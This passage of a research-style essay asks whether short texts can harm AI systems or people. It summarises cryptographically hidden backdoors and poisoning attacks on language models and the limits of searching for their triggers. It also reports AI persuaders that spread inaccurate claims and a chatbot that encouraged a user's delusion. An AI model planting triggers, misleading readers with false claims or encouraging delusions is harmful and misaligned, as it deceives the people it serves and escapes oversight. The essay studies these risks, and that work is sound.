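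When the trigger is a digital signature, a searcher can't tell when they are getting closer, because a signature with one wrong digit fails as completely as a random one. Signatures of a common type are 512 bits long, or about 79 characters in an alphabet of 93, so the trigger would fit in a tweet. It would look like gibberish, but the developer could instead use a coherent sentence, chosen secretly at random from 2^100 of them, and store only a scrambled version of it for comparison. A blind search at a billion tests a second would take about 20 trillion years on average to find that sentence.

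With signatures, someone who inspected the classifier's parameters might notice the extra component but couldn't work out how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a second construction, for certain simple networks, that hides the trigger even from someone who can see every parameter. Their proofs concern classifiers, but *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build cryptographic checks into transformer language models.

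There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a digital signature check by accident, but less exotic triggers can also leave a tester with nothing to guide the search. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who suspected this could try to imitate the year, but the imitation would have to be convincing. Without that suspicion, the tester might search for a long time, because the inputs tried would all produce perfect behaviour and give no sign of which were closer to the trigger.

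An attacker can plant a simple trigger without controlling the training process. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues mixed documents containing a trigger phrase into the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make the models write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The largest model required no more than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much text. An outsider could plausibly get 250 documents into a collection that developers gather from the web. The harm was deliberately mild, and the experiment doesn't show whether a similar number would plant a more complicated behaviour that survives safety training.

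Searches can miss such triggers even though they are not cryptographically hidden. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants received a language model and a list of the outputs that planted triggers would cause, and tried to recover the triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovery, about what they would have scored by guessing sentences similar to the known examples. Other strings that caused the same outputs were much easier to find. A successful search therefore proves that a hazard exists, but the string it finds may not be the planted trigger, and removing that string may leave the planted trigger in place.

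These difficulties are the main reason for estimating probabilities without finding examples. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a particular result, but if the results behave like random numbers, about one input in 2^256 will give it. The structure of the function justifies this estimate even though no search can produce an example. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes making similar estimates for AI systems by analyzing a network's internal workings instead of testing it on particular inputs. At present, this works only on very small or random networks, and the failure of every method to beat guesses of zero shows that much work remains.

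The conclusion to draw from a failed search for hazardous texts depends on the kind of search. If a billion random texts are all harmless, then probably fewer than about 3 in a billion texts from that distribution are hazardous. Applied to all 10^93 coherent texts, that rate would still allow up to 3 × 10^84 hazardous ones. A failed guided search sets no upper limit on how common they are unless we assume something about how often such searches succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues note that an optimizer may stop at a text that is only better than its neighbours, or search the wrong kind of input.

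When a guided search fails to find a hazardous text, that is better evidence that attackers won't find one than that none exists. If a developer with full access to a model and a large budget can't find one, an outsider with the same methods and less access probably won't either. This holds only until someone improves the methods, and it doesn't apply to anyone who planted a trigger, since they don't need to search.

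## Can text or images act on people without persuading them?

Some inputs harm people without persuading them. The best-documented case is flashing light that triggers seizures, the example Udell chose for his comparison. In 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* triggered seizures among viewers in Japan, which *Reflex Epilepsy* (Hanif and Musick, 2021) describes as reaching epidemic proportions. The viewers didn't need to follow the story or believe anything in it to be affected.

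Hanif and Musick report that 2 to 10 per cent of people with epilepsy are photosensitive, with the higher estimates coming from patients aged 7 to 19. The share of the whole population must be far smaller, since most people don't have epilepsy. Flashes are most dangerous at 15 to 25 per second, and the risk rises with brightness, contrast and length of exposure. They excite neurons in the visual cortex, which is unusually excitable in photosensitive people, perhaps because the signals that normally inhibit it are too weak. Once enough neurons fire together, the activity can spread to areas that control movement.

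Flashing light can set off seizures, but that is little evidence that a particular sequence of characters could, because a string of 280 characters can't flash. Sharply contrasting stripes also set off seizures in some photosensitive people, and lines of print resemble stripes, but any other text in the same layout would have the same stripes. The device that shows the text usually determines its brightness, contrast and size.

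### Reading epilepsy

A closer parallel is reading epilepsy, in which reading sets off all or nearly all of a person's seizures. MedLink, an online reference work on neurology, describes two forms. In the more common one, the muscles around the jaw and mouth jerk briefly. If the person keeps reading, the jerks may spread to the trunk and limbs and end in a convulsion. In the other form, with only about ten reported cases, the person loses the ability to read for a minute or more. One man first stopped recognizing uncommon letters, then common ones such as "A", and finally numbers. After a minute or two, he could recognize them again, in the reverse order.

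Nobody knows how many people have reading epilepsy, but it is clearly rare. MedLink cites one specialist who saw seven cases among thousands of patients with epilepsy. The International League Against Epilepsy gives a median age of onset of 17.5 years and considers the outlook good, since the seizures respond to medication and patients can avoid them by reading less. Reading less can be a serious restriction for someone whose education or job depends on it.

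The seizures usually take much longer to start than a short text takes to read. MedLink gives a typical delay of 3 to 20 minutes for the jaw-jerking form. A person reading 240 words a minute finishes a 280-character text in about 12 seconds and could read 15 to 100 such texts before the first jerk.

There is at least one exception. A 41-year-old man with the form that takes away the ability to read sometimes had a seizure after reading something as brief as a road sign, if he was under stress. At other times it took up to ten minutes of reading. For him, a road sign could be a hazardous input in the broad sense that includes any harm to the reader. But nothing in the case suggests that the sign's wording mattered, and he kept his goals. He stopped reading when he felt a seizure coming because he was afraid of a convulsion.

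### The act of reading and the content of the text

A text can be hazardous in Udell's sense only if what it says or how it is spelled makes a difference. The International League Against Epilepsy now notes that the trigger for a patient with reading epilepsy can be quite specific, such as silent reading only, one particular language, or one kind of material, like written music. An official definition from 1989 described the seizures as independent of the text's content, but later cases show that this is too simple.

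Two Japanese patients in MedLink's review show how specific the trigger can be. A 14-year-old boy had jaw jerks every time he read an English textbook, but only sometimes when he read a Japanese one for a long time. The other patient's brain produced abnormal electrical spikes during prolonged letter-by-letter reading of strings in katakana, a Japanese script used mainly for names and foreign words. Strings in the other two Japanese scripts didn't have this effect, and neither did whole paragraphs in any of the three.

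The katakana strings are probably the closest recorded match for the runs of characters that Udell imagined. But they affected someone who already had reading epilepsy, they took a long time to work, and any long enough series of them might have had the same effect.

Much of the effect of content may come from the effort of reading it. MedLink notes that seizures become more likely when reading is difficult, prolonged and less automatic, which would explain why reading a foreign language is more likely to trigger them than reading a native one. The evidence that meaning has a separate effect is mixed. One patient had significantly fewer abnormal discharges when reading invented words than real ones, which suggests that understanding the words contributed. Another had more spikes when sounding words out than when recognizing them whole. These are single patients, who may have different disorders.

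The most striking claim that a text's content can trigger seizures comes from *Occipital lobe epilepsy presenting as content‐specific reading‐induced seizures* (Kyper, Chorny and Tatum, 2026). The patient, a 19-year-old woman who loved reading, had three convulsions in a year, all while reading. Her triggers were a mathematics textbook and complex, emotionally charged novels, especially *War and Peace*. Doctors recorded her brain activity while she silently read a new paperback copy of that novel. Within five minutes her vision blurred, the words seemed to float off the page to the right, and she had a convulsion.

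This doesn't show that Tolstoy's words were responsible. The book had small, high-contrast print, and Kyper and colleagues attribute the seizures to a combination of formatting and complex meaning. The patient also expected this book to be dangerous. To separate these explanations, she would have had to read the same passage in large type and an easy book in small type, but Kyper and colleagues report neither test.

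Music provides somewhat better evidence that meaning or emotion can help set off a seizure. In musicogenic epilepsy, which affects an estimated one person in ten million, hearing music causes seizures, and for some patients just thinking of a melody is enough. The trigger varies greatly from patient to patient and may be a certain artist or instrument. Hanif and Musick cite a brain-imaging study in which emotionally charged music provoked a seizure and neutral music did not.

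If text works in a similar way, a text that triggers a seizure in one patient would be harmless to nearly everyone else, including most people with epilepsy. A text that triggers seizures in everyone seems very unlikely. An attacker targeting one patient would have to know their history, and could probably do more harm with a flashing image than with a sentence.

### Adversarial images for people

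Seizures depend on an unusual brain, so adversarial images are a better test of whether images can act on ordinary people without persuading them. Researchers can design these images with computer vision models and show them to anyone with normal eyesight.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested altered photographs on 38 people. They couldn't compute gradients through a human brain, so they used ten image-recognition networks as surrogates, each with an added filter that blurred the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does. They altered the photographs until the networks mistook, for example, a cat for a dog. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 13 per cent. The changes were visible, but a person with time to look would still recognize the cat.

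The participants saw each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted any further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Such a short exposure causes mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small additional effect easier to detect. It also leaves little time for signals to travel back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The ten networks had no such feedback, so the brain resembles them more closely when its processing time is this short.

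People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any visual noise might have that effect. To check, Elsayed and colleagues also tested photographs with the same pattern of changes added upside down. The flipped pattern was just as strong, but it no longer lined up with the features of the photograph and almost never fooled the networks.

| Pair of categories | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the pattern upside down |
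|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In each group, roughly two-thirds of the participants did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down, whereas about half would have if the changes had acted only as noise. The difference in average accuracy was highly significant for vegetables and for animals that people are not afraid of, and of borderline significance for spiders and snakes.

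A further test showed that the changes could steer a person's answer. Elsayed and colleagues showed participants a picture that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane, altered to look more like a dog or a cat to the networks. Both answers were wrong, so a general loss of image quality couldn't favour one of them. In all three groups, people chose the intended category more than half the time. The bias was statistically significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

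The effect largely disappears when people have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback within the brain may correct the error, in which case people are fundamentally more robust than these networks. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different changes, which researchers can't find using networks without feedback. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and this matters for hazardous texts because a reader can normally look at a text for as long as they like.

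Two later experiments make the second explanation harder to dismiss. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes so subtle that a person might take them for a harmless imaging artifact. The changes still influenced people's choices, though the effect was much weaker than on a neural network, which may label a picture of an elephant as a clock with high confidence.

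In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger changes in what people reported seeing by designing images with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network ignores many of the meaningless details that fool an ordinary one, so an attack on it has to alter features that people also use. Small image changes designed with the resistant networks often altered people's reports, while changes of a similar size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. People's apparent immunity to small changes therefore depended partly on which network was used to design them.

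It is harder to say whether people and networks make these mistakes for the same reasons. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that people can make sense of images that fool machines, including handwritten digits in which the attack changed up to 14 per cent of the pixels. But people can work out why a machine misread a digit without misreading it themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that even the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for such factors.

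This criticism applies less to the experiment with brief exposures. Elsayed and colleagues excluded photographs that people could identify from colour or brightness, and they compared the pattern with an upside-down copy that kept most of its superficial features. The evidence for a real effect on perception is fairly good, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the viewing time and on the networks used to design the images.

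An attacker can make subtler changes to an image than to a text. Adjusting thousands of pixels slightly can leave a picture looking almost the same, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces one character with another, which a reader can see even if they don't always notice it.

### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

A language model can also predict how the brain will respond to a sentence. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, report that this works even with models trained on only about as many words as a child hears while growing up. Someone searching for sentences that produce a particular brain response could use these predictions to score candidates.

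Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. The language network is a set of brain areas that respond when a person reads or hears language. Volunteers read six-word sentences in a scanner that tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted how strongly the language network responded to a sentence from the activations of a GPT-2 model processing the same sentence.

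With the formula, they could score sentences that nobody had read in the scanner. They searched a large collection of existing text for the sentences with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed these to new volunteers. The high-scoring sentences produced stronger activity in the language network than ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring ones produced weaker activity. The predictions held for people whose brain data had not been used to fit the formula, so the search had found something that readers have in common.

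This was a guided search for short texts with a chosen physical effect on people, and it succeeded with texts of only six words. In that respect it comes closer to Udell's worry than anything in the research on epilepsy. But the effect was an ordinary part of reading. The sentences that raised activity most tended to be surprising and slightly odd in grammar or meaning, without being complete gibberish. The network probably responded strongly because such sentences take more work to understand. Familiar, predictable sentences take little work, and meaningless strings contain little to understand.

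A change in brain activity is also very different from a change in goals. A difficult crossword clue presumably makes the language network work harder too, but it doesn't change the solver's goals. Tuckute and colleagues measured how strongly that network responded while a person read, which can't show what the person wanted afterwards. To search for texts that change goals, someone would need a score that predicts goals, and fitting that score would require examples of texts that had already changed goals at least slightly.

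The search also covered only existing sentences. A search that composed new ones could go further, but it would rely on the formula in a range where nobody had checked it.

### Altered words and human readers

The most direct evidence on whether texts that fool models also affect people comes from word-substitution attacks. An attacker takes a text that a classifier labels correctly, such as a negative film review, and replaces some words with near-synonyms until the classifier mislabels it. The substitutions are supposed to preserve the meaning, so a person should still read the review as negative.

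Substitutions made to fool a model also make a text harder for people to understand, but people usually still understand it. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* describes a survey in which 378 people read texts altered by nine methods of this kind. They correctly understood the intent of about 72 per cent of the altered texts, compared with nearly 89 per cent of the originals.

The remaining errors are not good evidence of a hidden weakness in human readers. Some substitutions change what the sentence means. If an attack turns "hate" into "love", a person who reads the result as friendly has understood it correctly. The attacks also often produce awkward English. In one example from *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024), a film's "predictable plot" becomes a "predictable conspiring", and its "paper thin supporting characters" become "paper lean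 favours qualities". People struggle with such text for the same reason they struggle with a bad translation.

Readers also tend to notice that something is wrong, though far from always. According to Tonni and colleagues, survey participants attributed about 60 per cent of the altered texts to a computer, compared with 21 per cent of the originals. Asked to point out the altered words, they found about 45 per cent. In an earlier test with film reviews, judges sorted real and altered sentences correctly 69 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. A warning that some texts were fake may have made participants more suspicious than usual.

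The survey predates the recent surge in large language models, which can rewrite a sentence far more fluently than a program that swaps one word at a time. A current model could probably produce altered texts for attacking a classifier that fewer people would find suspicious, but this wouldn't give the texts any more power over their readers.

Nobody designed these attacks to affect human readers, so the results show only that effects on models rarely carry over to people. They don't rule out texts that affect people in some other way. The image experiments are a reason for caution, because ordinary networks also seemed poor guides to human vision until researchers used a different kind.

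### From seizures and perception to goals

Some inputs can certainly cause seizures without persuading anyone, though only in susceptible people, and the evidence that particular words matter is weak. Images can influence what ordinary viewers perceive, and the influence can be strong if the surrogate is good enough. Neither the experiments nor the medical cases show that an input can give a person new goals.

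The nearest thing to such an effect is a symptom of photosensitive epilepsy. Hanif and Musick report that about 10 per cent of patients with television-induced seizures feel "drawn like a magnet" to the screen before a convulsion. Some photosensitive people also cause their own seizures, for example by waving their spread fingers between their eyes and the sun, and often describe this as a compulsion. In these cases a visual pattern seems to produce something like a desire that goes against the person's interests. But the desire is for the pattern itself, and there is no sign that it displaces what the person otherwise cares about.

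Replacing someone's goals would probably be much harder than causing a seizure. A seizure requires only that too many neurons fire together, which can happen in many ways. To turn a careful researcher into a deceiver, a text would have to change his goals while leaving his memory, language and ability to plan intact. Random disruption is very unlikely to produce such a specific change. In Udell's hierarchy, a copy who had a seizure would send back no answer or a garbled one, which the copy above could notice much more easily than a deliberately slanted answer.

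Altered perception is a more practical concern because it can lead people to act against their interests without changing their goals. Elsayed and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that someone might affect an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the politician look less trustworthy. A voter misled by the photograph would still want an honest government but would vote on a false impression of who could provide it.

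None of these experiments measured people's goals before and after, so they can't rule out a very small change. But there is no known case of a string of characters changing the goals of someone who didn't understand it, though books and speeches have changed people's goals many times through their meaning.

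## How far can a short text change what a person believes or does?

Short texts change what people do, though usually only a little. The best measurements come from American pharmacies and clinics, which have sent patients different reminders to get vaccinated and then checked who did. Researchers call such a trial a megastudy because it tests many messages at once on one large group and compares them on the same outcome.

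### Reminders sent to millions of patients

Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive no message or one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination. On average, the reminders raised the vaccination rate by 2.0 percentage points over three months. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a health-communication network, 29.4 per cent of the patients who got no message had a flu shot at Walmart, and the best reminder added 2.9 points. That reminder consisted of two plain texts sent three days apart, the second of which said a flu shot was "waiting for you". Other reminders included a joke, a claim that more Americans than ever were getting the shot, or a request to text back a promise.

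A later megastudy, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), was five times as large. It covered 3.66 million patients of CVS, another pharmacy chain, who had all had their first course of COVID-19 vaccine. It compared sending no message with sending one of eight sets of texts recommending a booster. Each text was shorter than 280 characters, though some patients got several on the same day.

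| What the texts added to a plain reminder | Effect after 30 days (percentage points) | Effect after 90 days (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A suggested day, time and place | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Local infection rates | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| The name of the patient's own pharmacy team | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| A recommendation from the national health agency | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Nothing | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Protection for holiday gatherings | 0.98 | 0.82 |
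| A free ride to the pharmacy | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Sources of reliable information | 0.95 | 0.88 |

For every 100 people who received the text messages, about one got a booster shot within the month who otherwise wouldn't have. The choice of messages made little difference, since the best set beat the worst by only a quarter of a percentage point. The set that was best after 30 days was no longer the best after 90.

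These texts probably worked by reminding people of something they were already willing to do. The CVS patients had all chosen vaccination before. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations*, a trial with 2,000 people covered by a health system's vaccination policy, reports that texts raised compliance by 4.9 points after two weeks, but the difference was no longer significant after four. This suggests that some texts only get people to act sooner. Persuading people to intend to do something also doesn't guarantee that they will do it. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, asking people to think of arguments for vaccination raised their intention to get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but the 1.3-point rise in actual vaccinations could easily have been chance.

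### Why the best of many messages looks better than it is

When researchers test many messages and pick the one with the best result, that result tends to be partly luck. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, warn that this "winner's curse" makes the message look more effective than it is.

Suppose all 22 Walmart messages truly raised the vaccination rate by 2.0 percentage points. With about 30,000 patients in each group, chance alone would typically move a group's rate by about 0.26 points. The highest of the 22 rates would usually be about 0.5 points above the average (1.9 times 0.26), so that group's message would seem to add 2.5 points although it was no better than the others.

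The actual winner added 2.9 points, which is more than luck would normally produce, so it probably was better than most. Milkman and colleagues corrected for luck with James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls each result towards the overall average, and this lowered the winner's effect to 2.7 points. A smaller study, *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021), also supports the winning idea. It tested 19 messages on 47,306 patients before a doctor's appointment, and vaccination rates rose by an average of 5 per cent. Milkman and Rogers report that the best message reminded patients twice and described the shot as reserved for them.

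The corrected figures also give a rough idea of what a much larger search might find. If the best of 22 messages is 0.7 points better than average, the standard deviation of their true effects is probably about 0.4 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 10^93 messages would be 20.5 standard deviations above average and would raise vaccination by roughly 10 points. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates so far from 22 messages, and it covers only texts that a pharmacy would be willing to send.

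People are also bad at guessing which message will work. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which message would work best in the Walmart study, and both groups wrongly expected the free ride to do best at CVS. Expert judgment would therefore be a poor substitute for testing on real readers.

### One message compared with a conversation

Persuading readers is harder than reminding them, because they may disagree at the start. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 language models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, which were shown to 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the returns diminished so sharply that the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing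 coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both has little more to gain from size.

A conversation persuades people more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted ratings 2.9 points more than its message did, a 41 per cent increase. This implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points.

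Even the single message was about 1,200 characters long, or more than four tweets. The amount of information mattered most in the conversations. Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. A tweet has room for only a few such claims. The claims don't have to be true to persuade, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate ones.

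Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did.

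Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI systems to human speed and about 55 words per message, slightly longer than a tweet. Under these limits, the systems did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Both still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points over a conversation of several messages. This supports the point in the reply to Udell's essay that a text can work in instalments, each too short to do much alone. Neither of the two later studies measured what a single message of tweet length can do.

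The effects mostly faded. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, and the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Talking to an AI system also led people to give more real money to charity. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI system gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more than the neutral group. When the participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

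In the most dramatic result, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. But people who change their minds about a policy usually still want the same things, such as a safe country or lower bills, and have only changed their view of how to get them. None of these experiments shows a text replacing a person's goals. However, participants were very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims, so a reader can be misled while believing that the persuader has argued honestly.

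### Has a short text ever converted anyone?

Udell's case for ideological arguments starts from the fact that speeches and manifestos have converted people. In his *Confessions*, Augustine of Hippo gives a famous example with a much shorter text. He was sitting in a garden in Milan in 386, torn over whether to give up his old life, when he opened a copy of Paul's letters at random and read one passage. The passage is about 200 characters long in English and tells the reader to abandon drunkenness and lust and turn to Christ. Augustine says his doubts vanished at once and he didn't need to read further.

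The last passage Augustine read before a lasting change in his goals would fit in a tweet. But it can't have been enough by itself, since millions of other people have read it without changing their lives. His mother was a Christian who had hoped for years that he would convert, he had been listening to the sermons of the bishop of Milan, and earlier that day a visitor had told him about two officials who gave up their careers after reading the life of a saint. A close friend was with him and converted minutes later. The story also comes from Augustine's own account, written more than ten years afterwards, and people tend to remember a long change as a single moment.

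Research on conversion supports the same conclusion. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small apocalyptic religious group in California. They concluded in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) that hearing the group's message was far from enough to convert someone. Converts typically had lasting problems, had reached a turning point in their lives, had formed close ties with members, had few strong ties outside the group and spent a lot of time with it. The study was small and relied heavily on what people said about their own pasts, so the exact list of conditions is uncertain. But its findings fit the common observation that people join movements through friends and relatives.

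A short text can therefore complete a conversion that other influences have prepared. To show that the text alone caused the conversion, we would need to compare people who read it with similar people who didn't, and nobody has done this for a change as large as Augustine's. The vaccination and persuasion experiments made such comparisons and found much smaller effects.

This is mildly reassuring for HCH, where each copy of the researcher works alone on a narrow question, without most of the usual conditions for conversion. But one condition, an existing relationship with the persuader, is present in an unusual form, because every message comes from a copy of the reader himself, whom he has good reason to trust. The persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. If a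 few copies were converted, they would be much more convincing to the rest than a stranger would be.

### Why a threat can be short

A threat doesn't have to change what the reader wants, only what they expect to happen. It can therefore be much shorter than an argument for a new set of values. If L is the harm threatened, C is the cost of giving in, and Δp is how much more likely the harm is if the reader refuses than if they give in, then a reader who weighs only these costs will give in when:

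Δp × L > C

Suppose someone demands £500 and threatens harm that the reader would pay £10,000 to avoid. Paying is worthwhile if refusing makes the harm more than 5 percentage points more likely. That difference in likelihood depends on whether the sender can cause the harm, would do so after a refusal, and would hold back if paid. If a blackmailer will publish compromising photographs either way, the difference is zero, however terrible the photographs are.

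A short threat can change what a person does because most of what makes it credible is outside the text. Someone blackmailed over photographs, for example, already knows whether the photographs exist. Since at least 2018, criminals have sent emails claiming to have secretly filmed the recipient through a webcam, and have quoted one of the recipient's real passwords as proof. The password usually comes from an old data leak and is not evidence that a film exists. But because it is real and private, those few characters make the rest of the message much easier to believe. These emails lead some people to act against their interests without changing their goals.

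Carrying out a threat usually leaves the sender worse off and can't undo the refusal, so the sender needs either a reason to do it, such as protecting a reputation with future victims, or a mechanism that does it automatically. In Udell's imagined theorem, a proof that the punishment will follow takes the place of that reason or mechanism, and someone could use a short question to ask the researcher to run the search that produces the proof. The proof would also need true assumptions about the world, because a valid proof from false assumptions doesn't show that anyone will be punished. A researcher who can't check the assumptions might reasonably put Δp close to zero.

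A reader who reliably refuses all threats gives senders less reason to make them, provided the senders know of this policy. The policy matters more than usual in HCH because the copies are so alike. If one copy would give in to a threat, most copies in the same situation would too, so a sender who finds one threat that works can keep using it.

### What Roko's basilisk shows

Roko's basilisk is the best-known attempt at a threat that works just by being read. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. It suggested that a future AI system, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done enough to help create it. Anyone who had never heard the argument would be safe, so reading it was supposed to create the danger. Yudkowsky reacted angrily, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five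 years.

Once the AI system in Roko's argument exists, it has nothing to gain by punishing anyone, since punishment can't change what people did earlier. This is an extreme form of the usual problem with carrying out threats. The argument avoids it only if people in the past can predict the system's choice well enough for its policy of punishment to influence them, and a person in 2010 couldn't predict the decisions of an unbuilt machine in anything like that detail. A different AI system might also just as well punish people for helping. Without a reason to think one system more likely than the other, the reader doesn't know which demand to obey, and Δp is about zero.

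Some readers were nonetheless distressed. Roko's own post mentioned someone who had terrible nightmares about a related idea. This suggests that an abstract argument can frighten someone who takes its assumptions seriously, even if the argument is unsound. However, the evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and nobody measured how many readers were affected or how badly. There is also no well-documented case of a reader going beyond fear and taking up new goals because of the post alone.

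The original post was far longer than a tweet and relied on theories of decision-making that the forum's regular users already knew. The idea fits in a sentence, though, and journalists have repeated it to a very large audience, most of whom seem to have found it funny or puzzling. So if the short version is hazardous at all, it is hazardous only to readers who already hold some unusual beliefs.

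The ban probably made the argument more frightening by suggesting that an expert considered it dangerous. It also made the post famous. Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought the argument worked, and had objected to someone publishing what they believed to be a harmful idea. The episode shows that people's reactions to a threat can make it seem more credible, but the failure of this one threat is little evidence about whether a sound argument of this kind exists.

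### Texts that harm one particular reader

Experiments that report averages can miss a text that badly harms a few people. In the CVS study, the statistical uncertainty in most messages' effects was about 0.05 percentage points. If a message had caused one patient in 10,000 to avoid vaccination permanently, the vaccination rate would have changed by only 0.01 points, too little to detect even with 3.66 million people.

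The evidence is mixed on whether an AI system can find a person's weak points by tailoring its messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages that matched a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and contrasts it with 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalization added only 0.4 points on average. But the models in those experiments had such information as the participants' age, politics and initial opinions, and nothing about a recent death, an old trauma or a secret, any of which could make a sentence that is harmless to everyone else painful or coercive for one person.

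A short piece of information can harm a reader with unusual plans. In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors couldn't see his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide, which is correct for some uses, such as cleaning, but not for food. Almost anyone else could have read that answer without harm, and it contributed to the poisoning only by giving a bad idea to a man who was already experimenting on himself.

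Psychosis can make nearly any text hazardous to a reader. People with the condition sometimes believe that ordinary headlines or advertisements contain messages meant for them. The particular words may matter very little, because most of the meaning these readers find comes from the illness, and another headline might have had the same effect.

Most of the recent reports of psychological harm from chatbots involve long conversations. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described one such case in *"You're Not Crazy": A Case of New-onset AI-associated Psychosis* (2025). A 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged the idea. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. One case can't show how much each factor mattered,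 whether she would have become ill without the chatbot, or whether a single reply would have been enough.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people a week. This doesn't establish that the chatbot caused their symptoms, because many of them may have been ill before they used it, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how many similar people become ill without using one. In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, which is a reason to blame the accumulation of messages more than any single message.

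## Could an AI system find short texts that work on people?

An AI system would have much more difficulty finding texts that are hazardous to people than texts that are hazardous to a language model. Searches on language models succeed because they can use gradients and millions of trials, neither of which is possible with a living reader. The system could search using a model of the reader instead, but even the best current models of people miss most of what is particular to one person.

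### What a search against people lacks

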